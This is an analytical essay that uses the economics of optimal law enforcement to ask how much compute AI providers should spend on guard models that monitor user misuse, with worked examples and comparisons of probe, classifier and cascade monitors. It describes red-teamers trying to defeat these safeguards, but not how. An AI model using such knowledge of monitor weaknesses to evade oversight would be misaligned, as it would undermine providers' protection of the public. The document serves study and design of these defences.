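# How much compute to spend on monitoring AI outputs: an optimal enforcement analysis

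## The monitoring budget as an enforcement problem

Large AI providers, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), each publish a usage policy that sets out what customers may not do with their models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get around the company's safeguards among the uses it may prohibit. Providers check for violations with guard models, which are classifiers or language models that examine the inputs or outputs of another model. When a guard model flags a violation, the provider may withhold the response, and may then suspend or close the user's account.

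Guard models run on chips that could otherwise serve users. A provider with a fixed amount of computing power, or compute, therefore has to decide how to divide it between producing outputs and checking them. One way to measure this split is the monitoring share, which is the compute used by guard models as a percentage of the compute used to serve users. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts "safety reasoning" at up to 16% of total compute in some launches. If that total consisted only of serving and safety reasoning, the monitoring share would be 16/84, or about 19%.

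Developers know that monitoring involves a trade-off. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) weigh the proportion of misuse attempts that a detection method catches against its burden on developers and users, since it may flag too many benign queries, slow the service down, or be expensive to run. They add that the right intervention depends on the deployment and the kind of risk, which is surely true but doesn't settle how large the budget should be.

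Their stated aim is to make it "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors to reach dangerous capabilities. Withholding a response makes misuse difficult, while the prospect of losing an account makes it unappealing to someone who values the account. Economists who study law enforcement focus on this second mechanism. They ask how much a state should spend on catching offenders, given what catching them costs, how much the penalty hurts, and whether the prospect of it changes anyone's behaviour. A provider setting its monitoring budget needs answers to much the same questions.

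### One exchange, from prompt to ban

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question about a virus. The served model starts on an answer, and a guard model checks the prompt, the answer or both. Shah and colleagues list the earlier turns of the conversation, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user as other possible inputs. This context can matter a lot because, as OpenAI points out, a message that looks harmless alone may look different as part of a pattern across several conversations. But processing more text takes more compute and time, so the budget question includes how much text to give the guard model.

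Providers rarely give every exchange the same scrutiny. OpenAI describes a cascade of monitors, in which one that uses little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out content in the domain. A reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then compares the served model's output with a detailed taxonomy to determine how the system should respond. The public version of Safety Reasoner takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict and its reasoning.

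No employee takes part at this stage, but employees have already made the important choices by writing the rules and deciding how suspicious an exchange must look before the guard model flags it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such choice. Because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, it reported that biology-related blocks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. The threshold is therefore as much a policy choice as an engineering one, and a provider can revise it within weeks.

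Blocking means stopping a response before the user receives it, whether or not the provider also punishes the user. The system can end the conversation or replace the answer with a stock message. Fable 5's system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, so the user still gets a reply. For images and for its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI evaluates outputs step by step during generation and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some other circumstances, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, which spares the user a delay but means they may have read some or all of the response by the time the verdict arrives.

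People may review cases that go further than a block. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged conversation or account by looking at the surrounding exchanges and at behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation, or find a violation. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar step for the Gemini API, which software developers use to access Google's models. Authorised employees "may" assess flagged content and confirm or correct the automated classification.

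It's not clear how often a person decides whether to ban an account. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a hostile study of the moderation of OpenAI's older image generator DALL·E, concluded from users' Reddit posts that the automated system also carried out suspensions, and that users who received tens of warnings in as many minutes were fairly sure to lose their accounts. Forum posts about an older product are weak evidence of current practice. Still, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and it seems unlikely that a person reviewed each case carefully.

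The penalties usually come in steps. OpenAI separates warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and a user who continues violating the rules after a warning risks closure. Google may email the developer, then limit usage, then suspend access, and it closes accounts only as a last resort for serious violations. Anthropic warns API customers when violating behaviour across the whole account reaches certain thresholds, which is sensible where one account may carry the traffic of thousands of end users. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* also describes a measure between blocking and punishment, in which repeat violators may face more sensitive filters until they have gone a period with few or no violations.

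Users at all three companies can appeal an account suspension or closure, and the company's own staff hear the appeal. However, *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls providers apply to models in use, found no documented appeals process for refusals by Anthropic's safety classifiers. OpenAI refers users who object to a blocked prompt to its ordinary customer support. This difference is understandable, since a single block harms the user much less than a ban, but it means that mistaken blocks leave less of a record than mistaken bans.

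### The counterparts in law enforcement

Most of these steps have a fairly natural counterpart in the way a state enforces its laws.

| Step | Who or what settles it | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The provider's staff | Statute |
| Guard model checks the exchange | Software, at a threshold that staff chose | Patrol or audit |
| Block | Software | An officer who steps in before the offence |
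| Human review | Employees, for some flagged cases | Trial and conviction |
| Warning, suspension, ban | Employees, or in some cases software | Caution, fine, loss of a licence |
| Appeal | The provider's staff | Appeal to a higher court |

In enforcement terms, the detection probability, p, is the chance that the provider detects a violation. It can be measured per attempt or per account, and the two figures can differ greatly. Suppose a guard model catches 10% of attempts and each attempt is an independent draw. A user who makes twenty attempts then has an 88% chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). The real chance is likely lower, because a guard model that misses one request will probably miss similar ones.

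The sanction, s, is the loss that a detected user suffers, expressed in money. For a ban, this includes the cost and trouble of replacing the account. The expected sanction is the detection probability times the sanction, p × s. If detection leads to a ban that costs the user $200 (again an invented figure), one attempt with a 10% detection probability has an expected sanction of $20.

Deterrence covers violations that people don't attempt because they expect to lose more from detection than they would gain. In the example, a user who would gain $15 doesn't attempt the violation, but one who would gain $50 does. Deterrence requires users to have some idea of p and s, so a monitor they haven't heard of won't deter them, however accurate it is.

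Incapacitation does not require such awareness. It prevents further violations by removing the offender's access, as prison keeps a burglar off the street. A ban incapacitates even a user who never thought about the rules, but only until that user regains access.

A false positive occurs when the provider flags a permitted exchange or an innocent account as a violation. The legal counterparts are the needless search and the wrongful conviction, and the harm differs in about the same way. A student whose question about vaccines goes to a weaker model gets a slightly worse answer, while a developer may lose a working product if the provider mistakenly closes the company's account.

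### Where the comparison fails

Police mostly deal with offences that have already happened. A guard model can block a dangerous response before it causes harm, because the response has to pass through the provider's system first. Blocking would work even if users didn't know about it or didn't care about punishment. The compute a provider uses for monitoring can therefore have two benefits, stopping some responses immediately and raising the chance of a later sanction. A deterrence theory includes only the second. If the provider checks responses after sending them, to avoid delay, it loses most of the first benefit, and monitoring again closely resembles policing.

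Coverage also differs, since a tax authority can audit only a sample of returns, whereas software can check every exchange. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all of the model's tool-using work in external deployment, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". (That system checks for misbehaviour by the model, not by its users, but it uses compute in the same way.) Where there is enough compute to check every exchange, the budget mainly determines how thoroughly the monitor examines each one, rather than how many it examines.

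Human review makes monitoring scarce again. Misuse is rare, so most flagged traffic is benign, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that in practice review capacity determines how many false flags a monitor may raise. It cites earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which only 2% of an AI agent's runs could go to expensive human review. Suppose a provider handles ten million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are violations. A guard model that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. If the reviewers can handle only 10,000 cases a day, the provider can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold and miss more violations, let software decide most cases, or spend compute on a second, better guard model that sorts the flags first. Compute and staff are therefore partly substitutes, a trade-off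 that has no close equivalent for a police force.

The enforcer is also a private company selling the service it polices. An AI provider makes the rules, enforces them, judges violations and hears appeals, tasks that most states divide among separate bodies. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* objects that OpenAI imposed very broad prohibitions on DALL·E users without giving any justification. Whether or not its prison metaphor fits, the paper is right that these users have no legislature to complain to. They can leave, though, which pushes the provider towards leniency. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, waives human review of flagged content for customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring". There may be good reasons for this, such as confidential data, but it's an arrangement between a supplier and its customers. The provider pays for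 the guard models and loses revenue when it annoys honest users, while much of the harm from misuse falls on people who aren't its customers, so it has no obvious reason to choose the monitoring budget that would be best for everyone.

Finally, the provider can't imprison anyone, so its penalty is mostly loss of service. Providers can increase that loss. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which would hurt many people far more than losing a chatbot. A few cases reach the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, far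 fewer than its bans over the same months.

For most violators, then, the sanction is probably close to the replacement cost, c, which is the money and effort a banned user needs to regain equivalent access. This limits how much detection can deter. If c were $20 (an invented figure), even a monitor that caught every attempt would produce an expected sanction of only $20, and a user who expected to gain $500 from one successful violation would still try. More compute couldn't raise p any further, so the monitor could stop that user only by blocking the response.

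## The economic model of optimal enforcement

Most cases are less lopsided than a $20 penalty against a $500 gain, and their outcome depends on how much detection the enforcer buys. Gary Becker treated this as an ordinary economic choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He asked how much a society should spend on enforcing a law or, as he also put it, "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". The best number of offenses to permit is rarely zero. George Stigler observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that enough police could identify almost every speeding car, but hiring them would cost too much.

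*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveyed the several hundred articles that followed Becker's and set out a common model. A person can commit an act that brings them a gain g, which varies from person to person, and causes others a harm h. The enforcer spends m on detection, which produces a detection probability p(m). Each extra dollar raises p, but by less than the one before. A detected offender suffers a sanction s. Each person decides only once, so the detection probability per attempt is also the probability per account.

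A risk-neutral person, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, offends when

g > p(m) × s

Becker didn't think this rule required offenders to have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. He claimed that offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives.

### What the last dollar should buy

The enforcer wants to minimise the harm from violations plus the cost of detecting them. Write V(x) for the number of people whose gain exceeds x. These are the people who still offend when the expected sanction is x, so

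total cost = h × V(p(m) × s) + m

Now suppose the enforcer spends one more dollar. The detection probability rises by a small amount, p′(m), and the expected sanction rises by s × p′(m). Some people whose gain was just above the old expected sanction now stay out. If n people drop out for each dollar added to the expected sanction, the extra spending deters n × s × p′(m) of them, and each would have caused harm h. More spending pays as long as the harm it averts exceeds its cost, so the best budget satisfies

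n × h × s × p′(m) = 1

In words, the last dollar of monitoring should avert one dollar of harm. This condition applies only when the best budget lies between zero and the amount that deters everyone. If even the first dollar averts less than a dollar of harm, the best budget for deterrence is zero. If the last dollar needed to deter everyone still averts more than a dollar of harm, the enforcer should stop there, because nobody is left to deter.

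The average return on monitoring is a poor guide to how much to spend. A programme could avert $10 of harm per dollar overall and still be too big if the last million dollars averted very little. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies don't report even the average. In fiscal 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to check the labelling of furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. Those figures don't show whether it should have inspected more plants or fewer. Likewise, a count of banned accounts doesn't show whether an AI provider should do more monitoring or less.

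### Whether offenders' gains count

The condition above leaves out what offenders gain from their violations. Becker included it by defining the net damage from crime as the harm minus the gain to offenders. Polinsky and Shavell also count the gain. One of their examples is taking food from a cabin in the wilderness, where a hungry hiker might easily gain more than the owner loses.

On this accounting, some violations are worth allowing. The person on the margin gains exactly p × s, so deterring that person is worth h − p × s instead of h, and the condition becomes

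n × (h − p(m) × s) × s × p′(m) = 1

The enforcer should therefore normally stop raising detection before the expected sanction equals the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1984) call this "underdeterrence" in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*. Suppose the harm and the expected sanction are both $100, and the enforcer cuts detection until the expected sanction is $99. The people who now offend gain between $99 and $100 and cause $100 of harm, so society loses less than a dollar on each. If detection is at all expensive, that loss is tiny compared with what the enforcer saves.

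Stigler disagreed because he saw no evidence that society places a positive value on what people gain from murder, rape or arson. He allowed that there might be odd exceptions, such as an arsonist whose fire warms the neighbouring houses, but thought them too rare and unpredictable to limit punishment. Polinsky and Shavell count the gains, but accept that leaving them out would mean that society wants more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence, which tends to justify heavier sanctions and more detection. Complete deterrence can also be best when the gains count, provided that nobody could gain as much from a violation as it harms others.

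In AI usage policies, Stigler's position seems right for rules against fraud or help with weapons. It's less convincing for a broad rule that also prohibits a novelist's harmless violent scene, because the novelist's gain is an ordinary benefit of the product. A provider with broad rules therefore has some reason to tolerate minor violations, apart from the cost of finding them.

### The argument for heavy penalties and rare detection

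A 10% chance of losing $200 and a 1% chance of losing $2,000 both give an expected sanction of $20. A risk-neutral person treats them alike, but the 1% chance costs the enforcer much less to maintain. Whenever the penalty is below its maximum, the enforcer can raise it and lower the detection probability to keep the expected sanction the same, which saves money without changing anyone's behaviour. The best penalty is therefore the largest one available, combined with a low detection probability.

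Becker thought this reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely while catching few offenders. Extra police obviously cost money, and harsher sentences seemed to make up for having fewer of them. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that where fines are low, modern states could double them and significantly reduce enforcement costs without losing any deterrence. When they wrote, most American parking fines were below $50, and the penalty for underpaying income tax was typically about 20% of the shortfall, although the tax authorities had audited only 1.7% of individual returns in 1995.

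The logic is valid, but it depends on several premises that often fail. The most obvious is that the penalty can be raised high enough. For the expected sanction to equal the harm, the fine must be h/p, the harm divided by the probability of detection. An offense that causes $10,000 of harm and is detected 10% of the time therefore calls for a fine of $100,000, which few burglars could pay. Polinsky and Shavell cite a survey in which almost half of American jail inmates reported an income below $600 in the month before their arrest. States resort to prison when offenders can't pay, but an AI provider has no comparable sanction to fall back on.

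People may also care about more than the product p × s. A risk-averse person would rather face a 10% chance of losing $200 than a 1% chance of losing $2,000. Heavy, rare penalties therefore deter risk-averse people more, but they also place a greater burden on those who offend anyway. Polinsky and Shavell count that burden as a loss to society, so the best fine is generally below the maximum, with more detection to compensate.

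Becker suspected that many real offenders like risk. Early estimates for seven felonies usually found that the number of offences responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his framework, this means that offenders like risk, so replacing detection with severity weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell give a different explanation for prison sentences, which is that people discount distant years and much of the stigma comes with the first few. Under either explanation, the enforcer needs more detection than the simple argument implies.

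What about the cost of punishing people? A fine moves money from one person to another, so apart from collection costs society loses nothing. Prison hurts the prisoner and also costs taxpayers money. David Friedman, in *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*, compares punishments by their total cost per unit of deterrence, which is zero for a fine and well above one for prison. A ban is closer to prison on this measure, because the user loses something that nobody else collects. (Anyone who refuses to count offenders' gains might refuse to count this loss too, which would leave only the provider's own costs.)

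Polinsky and Shavell show that even though prison is costly, the best sentence is the longest possible one if offenders are risk neutral. If the state doubles the sentence and halves the probability of detection, prisoners serve the same total time and the police budget falls. The cost of punishment affects how much deterrence the state should seek. It favors milder penalties when it rises faster than the penalty does, or when offenders respond less to severity than to the probability of being caught.

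A heavier penalty can also reduce the chance that anyone imposes it. Becker mentions that judges and juries may become unwilling to convict, and Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may try harder to avoid detection. Similarly, an employee who reviews a flagged account at an AI company will probably hesitate if the only available penalty would shut down a business customer's product, particularly since the flag might be wrong.

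Deterrence depends on people noticing the probability of detection, which is a problem when that probability is very low. Polinsky and Shavell imagine people who treat every probability below 1% as if it were 1%. Raising detection from 0.5% to 1% would then deter nobody else. The enforcer could also cut detection from 1% to 0.5% without weakening deterrence, so misperception doesn't always justify more monitoring.

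Stigler's own objection is that offenders choose how much harm to do. If the state cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief might as well take $5,000. Penalties need to rise with the harm so that people who offend anyway have a reason to choose the lesser offence. Economists call this marginal deterrence. If a provider permanently banned users for any violation, a user who had already broken a minor rule would risk no further penalty by attempting something dangerous. The usual sequence of warning, suspension and ban preserves at least some marginal deterrence.

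People may also think a penalty unfair. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of double parking, where even a $100 fine might seem harsh. An expected sanction of $10 requires a 10% chance of detection if the fine is $100, but only 0.1% if the fine is $10,000. Limiting penalties can therefore greatly increase the detection needed to reach a given level of deterrence. But they note that a limit also makes each unit of detection less effective, so the best detection budget could be larger or smaller.

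### Four penalties and four budgets

A worked example shows how this can happen. All of its figures are invented. Suppose 10,000 people could each misuse a model once, and each misuse would cause $500 of harm. Their gains are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the calculation follows Stigler in not counting them. The provider doesn't block any responses, so monitoring can reduce harm only by deterring people. Spending m million dollars gives a detection probability of

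p = 1 − exp(−m)

The first million buys 63% detection, and the second raises it only to 86%.

Because gains are spread evenly, each dollar of expected sanction deters 100 people until it reaches $100, when nobody is left. Up to that point the total cost, in millions of dollars, is

5 × (1 − p × s/100) + m

This is lowest when exp(−m) = 20/s, so the best budget is ln(s/20) million dollars. For penalties below $20, the formula is negative, so the best budget is zero. For penalties above $120, the formula's budget would pay for more detection than is needed to deter everyone, so the provider should spend only enough to bring p × s to $100.

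| Penalty (s) | Best budget | Detection probability | Expected sanction | People who still offend | Remaining harm | Harm plus budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 0% | $0 | 10,000 | $5.00m | $5.00m |
| $60 | $1.10m | 67% | $40 | 6,000 | $3.00m | $4.10m |
| $100 | $1.61m | 80% | $80 | 2,000 | $1.00m | $2.61m |
| $200 | $0.69m | 50% | $100 | 0 | $0 | $0.69m |

These budgets come from comparing the value of one more percentage point of detection with its cost. With a $20 penalty, one more point adds 20 cents to the expected sanction, deters 20 people and prevents $10,000 of harm. The first point costs about $10,000 and every later one costs more, so there is no reason to spend anything on detection.

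With a $60 penalty, the same percentage-point increase in detection deters 60 people and averts $30,000 of harm. The provider should increase detection until another point costs $30,000, which happens at 67%. With a $100 penalty, a point averts $50,000 of harm, and the provider should increase detection to 80%. Each point averts more harm when the penalty is heavier, so at this stage the best budget rises with the penalty.

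With a $200 penalty, 50% detection produces an expected sanction of $100, which is as much as anyone could gain by offending. The provider stops there because no one is left to deter, although more detection would still be cheap. Another percentage point of detection would avert $100,000 of harm if anyone were still offending. The best budget peaks at $1.79 million, when the penalty is $120 and deterring everyone is only just worth the cost. Above $120, a heavier penalty deters everyone with less detection, so the budget falls.

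Penalties substitute for detection if the amount of deterrence stays fixed. To keep the expected sanction at $40, the provider has to spend $1.10 million when the penalty is $60, $0.51 million when it is $100, and $0.22 million when it is $200. The argument for maximal penalties relies on this comparison. But a provider that can deter people more cheaply will usually want to deter more of them. For penalties between $20 and $120, this second effect is larger, so penalties and detection are complements. A provider whose bans hurt very little shouldn't expect to save on monitoring by making them hurt somewhat more.

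Counting the offenders' gains makes little difference in this example because the harm is at least five times any offender's gain. The best budget falls from $1.10 million to about $1.02 million for the $60 penalty, and from $1.61 million to $1.44 million for the $100 penalty. The other two budgets don't change. The dispute over whether to count gains would matter much more for minor violations.

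The size of the harm matters more. If each misuse caused $5,000 of harm, the best budget with a $20 penalty would be $2.30 million instead of zero. That budget would deter only 1,800 of the 10,000 people but would avert $9 million of harm. So monitoring for deterrence may be worthwhile even with a weak penalty, if violations are harmful enough and at least some people have little to gain from them.

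### Costs that depend on how many people offend

In the example, the provider pays for detection but handles each detected user for free. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) separates these two kinds of cost. Fixed enforcement costs don't depend on the number of offenders. For example, an agency that tests the water in a lake pays for the test whether or not anyone has polluted it. Variable enforcement costs, such as the cost of prosecuting each polluter, rise with the number of offenders.

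A guard model that reads every exchange is mostly a fixed cost in this sense, although the bill grows with traffic. Staff reviews, appeals and the expensive second stage of a cascade are closer to variable costs, but they aren't purely variable because innocent users cause some of the flags.

Fixed and variable enforcement costs affect the penalty differently. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a polluter causes $10,000 of harm and has a 50% chance of being detected, and imposing a fine costs the state $3,000. The best fine is $23,000, which is the harm divided by the detection probability, plus the cost of imposing the fine. The polluter then faces an expected fine of $11,500, which covers the harm and the $1,500 the state can expect to spend on imposing the fine. The cost of testing the water isn't in the formula because it doesn't rise with each additional polluter. It affects the fine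 indirectly, by changing how much detection is worth buying.

Variable costs have a less predictable effect on the best detection probability. They make each undeterred offender more expensive for society, which favours more detection, but they also make each detection more expensive. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best probability can initially rise or fall as these costs increase, and that it eventually falls to zero.

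In the worked example, this can happen abruptly. If the penalty stays at $60 and each detected user costs the provider $50 in review and appeals, the best budget falls only slightly, from $1.10 million to $1.06 million. At $200 per case, it falls to about $0.88 million. The provider then processes roughly 3,800 of the 6,500 people who still offend, at a cost of about $760,000, and the programme leaves society only about $120,000 better off than no enforcement. At $250 per case, the best budget is zero.

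The $200 penalty avoids this problem, because if it deters everyone there are no cases to process. A strong threat can therefore be cheap to maintain. Weak penalties keep producing cases to review, so a provider that uses them should examine its review costs as closely as its compute bill.

### One monitor for many rules

So far we have assumed that the enforcer has only one rule to enforce. But a police officer at the roadside can spot drivers who speed, run a red light or litter, and a language model with a long written policy can likewise check for many violations at once. Shavell (1989), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, calls this general enforcement, in contrast to specific enforcement, which targets one type of offender. Real AI monitoring mixes the two. OpenAI's small classifiers for biology and self-harm are fairly specific, while a reasoning model that applies a whole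 policy is more general.

With general enforcement, the budget condition has to count the harm averted under every rule. If the last dollar averts 60 cents of harm from fraud and 40 cents from harassment, it's worth spending, even though neither rule alone would justify it. If we analyzed each rule separately and assigned it the full cost of the monitor, we would recommend too little monitoring.

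General enforcement also weakens the case for maximal penalties. Suppose the detection probability is 10% for every violation and the maximum penalty is $200. A violation that causes $5 of harm needs a penalty of $50, and one that causes $20 of harm needs $200. Violations that cause more than $20 of harm also get the $200 penalty, so they are underdeterred.

If the $5 violation had its own monitor, the enforcer could raise its penalty to $200 and cut its detection probability to 2.5%. With a shared monitor, the same cut would apply to serious violations, whose penalty is already at the maximum. The enforcer therefore keeps detection high to deter serious violations and can set lower penalties for minor ones. Shavell finds that under purely general enforcement, the best sanctions start low, rise with the harm, and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts.

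Marginal deterrence can make this schedule steeper. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* finds that, when people choose which violation to commit, sanctions may need to rise more sharply with harm if all the acts share one detection probability. Suppose a user can choose between a violation that causes $10 of harm, with a penalty of $100, and one that causes $500 of harm, with the maximum penalty of $200. At 10% detection, the more harmful choice adds only $10 to the expected sanction. Cutting the lesser penalty to $60 widens the gap to $14 and moves some users to the less harmful violation. It also encourages some new minor violations, but the first small cuts cause little net loss to society because the new violators gain almost as much as the $10 of harm they each cause.

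The enforcer can also widen the gap by catching more of the worst violations. Polinsky and Shavell point out that police can discourage kidnappers from killing their victims by working harder to catch those who do. A provider could similarly use extra compute to check conversations about dangerous subjects. Raising the detection rate for these conversations from 10% to 30% would triple the expected sanction to $60 without changing the penalty. If a provider already bans people permanently for moderately serious violations, extra detection may be its main way of making the worst ones riskier.

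## What compute buys in detection

A provider chooses among a few kinds of monitor whose compute use differs by factors of thousands, and the ones that use more don't always catch more. The worked example with four penalties simplified this by assuming that detection varies smoothly with spending. Engineers also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of detection. In about a year, Anthropic cut the extra compute for its main defence against weapons-related misuse from 23.7% to about 1%, and the newer version is probably harder to defeat.

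### Detection at a fixed rate of false positives

A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch every violation. Guard models usually produce a score, and lowering the threshold for a flag catches more violations without extra compute but also produces more false positives. Anthropic blocks a band of harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls this band a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

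A provider can therefore catch more violations by using more compute or by accepting more false positives. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers fix the false positive rate, for example at 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and compare how many violations different monitors catch. The result is p(m) in the enforcement model.

### Probes, classifiers and reasoning monitors

The monitor that needs the least compute is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the served model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The model computes these anyway, so a simple probe only needs to take a weighted sum of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations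 per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

By the same approximation, the 27B model uses about 54 billion operations per token. If the separate classifier read every token once, its monitoring share would be about 15%. The probe's share would be less than 0.001%.

Probes use somewhat more resources than estimates often suggest. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* measured delays on a consumer graphics card of 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate guard models and about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shared the served model's computation. But *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that a probe adds nearly no overhead only if the system has kept the activations, and that estimates often leave out the memory and data transfer this requires. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time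 Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam's output fell by only 0.6%, but the probe ran on an additional GPU, which a full estimate would have to include.

A fine-tuned classifier costs more because it is a separate language model that has to process the text itself. Developers train it on examples of permitted and prohibited exchanges. Anthropic found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, raised inference costs by about 25%. The same filter would add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, since the filter's own cost wouldn't change.

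With reasoning monitors, such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, the provider also pays for the reasoning before the verdict. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), checking everything with a model as capable as the served one could double the cost of the service, even without long reasoning. That would be a monitoring share of 100%.

Spending more compute on a reasoning monitor doesn't necessarily make detection more accurate. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform its public reasoning monitor. The reasoning monitor's advantage is that staff can change a rule by editing the policy, without collecting new examples and retraining a classifier.

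Anthropic has found a way to use a capable model as a monitor with less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes having Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The system reuses its intermediate results from processing the conversation, so the assessment takes only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the assessment follows the response, it is better suited to finding offenders than to blocking that response.

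### How Anthropic cut the cost

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, checked prompts and outputs separately. They increased compute by about 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared their own implementation of that design with three successors. All four were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

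| System | What checks the exchange | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier for prompts, another for outputs | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier that reads outputs together with prompts | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
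| Production grade | A probe, then a probe and a classifier together for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the last-generation system, so 3.5 doesn't mean that monitoring adds 3.5% to serving compute. If the last-generation system added 23.7%, the other three would add about 36%, 6.6% and 0.8%. The 0.8% is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

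The vulnerability rates come from red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to defeat it. Anthropic offered them rewards of up to $35,000. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. The rate therefore measures how hard it is for skilled, motivated people to find a reliable way past the system, not the share of violations the system misses.

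These rates are also based on very few discoveries. Red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system, 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 to the cascade, and 1 in 198,000 to the production system. Even if the production system were as vulnerable as the last-generation system, red-teamers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading outputs in context helps. There is little evidence that the production system is more robust than the two before it, but it clearly uses much less compute.

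The exchange classifier used 50% more compute to cut the vulnerability rate by about half. The later systems improved the tradeoff between compute and detection, achieving similar or better results with much less compute.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first uses 1 unit per exchange and the second uses 3, then 100 exchanges take 100 units in the first stage and 10 × 3 = 30 in the second. The first stage therefore accounts for 100/130, or about 77%, of the total. Running only the second, larger classifier on all 100 exchanges would take 300 units.

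More generally, if the first stage costs a, the second costs b, and the first passes on a fraction e of exchanges, then

cost per exchange = a + e × b

With these numbers, a second stage that used no compute would reduce the total by only 23%, so it makes more sense to reduce the first stage's compute. The production system does this by using a probe, which brings a close to zero. In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If the second stage still uses 3 units, average compute per exchange falls from 1.3 units to 0.165, a factor of 7.9. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction.

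When the first stage uses almost no compute, total compute is roughly proportional to the share of exchanges that stage passes on, so the probe's threshold effectively determines how much compute monitoring uses. If staff lowered the threshold until the probe passed on 11% of exchanges instead of 5.5%, compute would roughly double.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because they use extra compute but don't cause refusals. In the trial, the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had passed on. Misses are more serious because a violation that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 95% of violations and the second catches 90% of those that reach it (both figures are invented), the cascade catches 85.5% of all violations.

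Adding a second monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same violations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger of those classifiers also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

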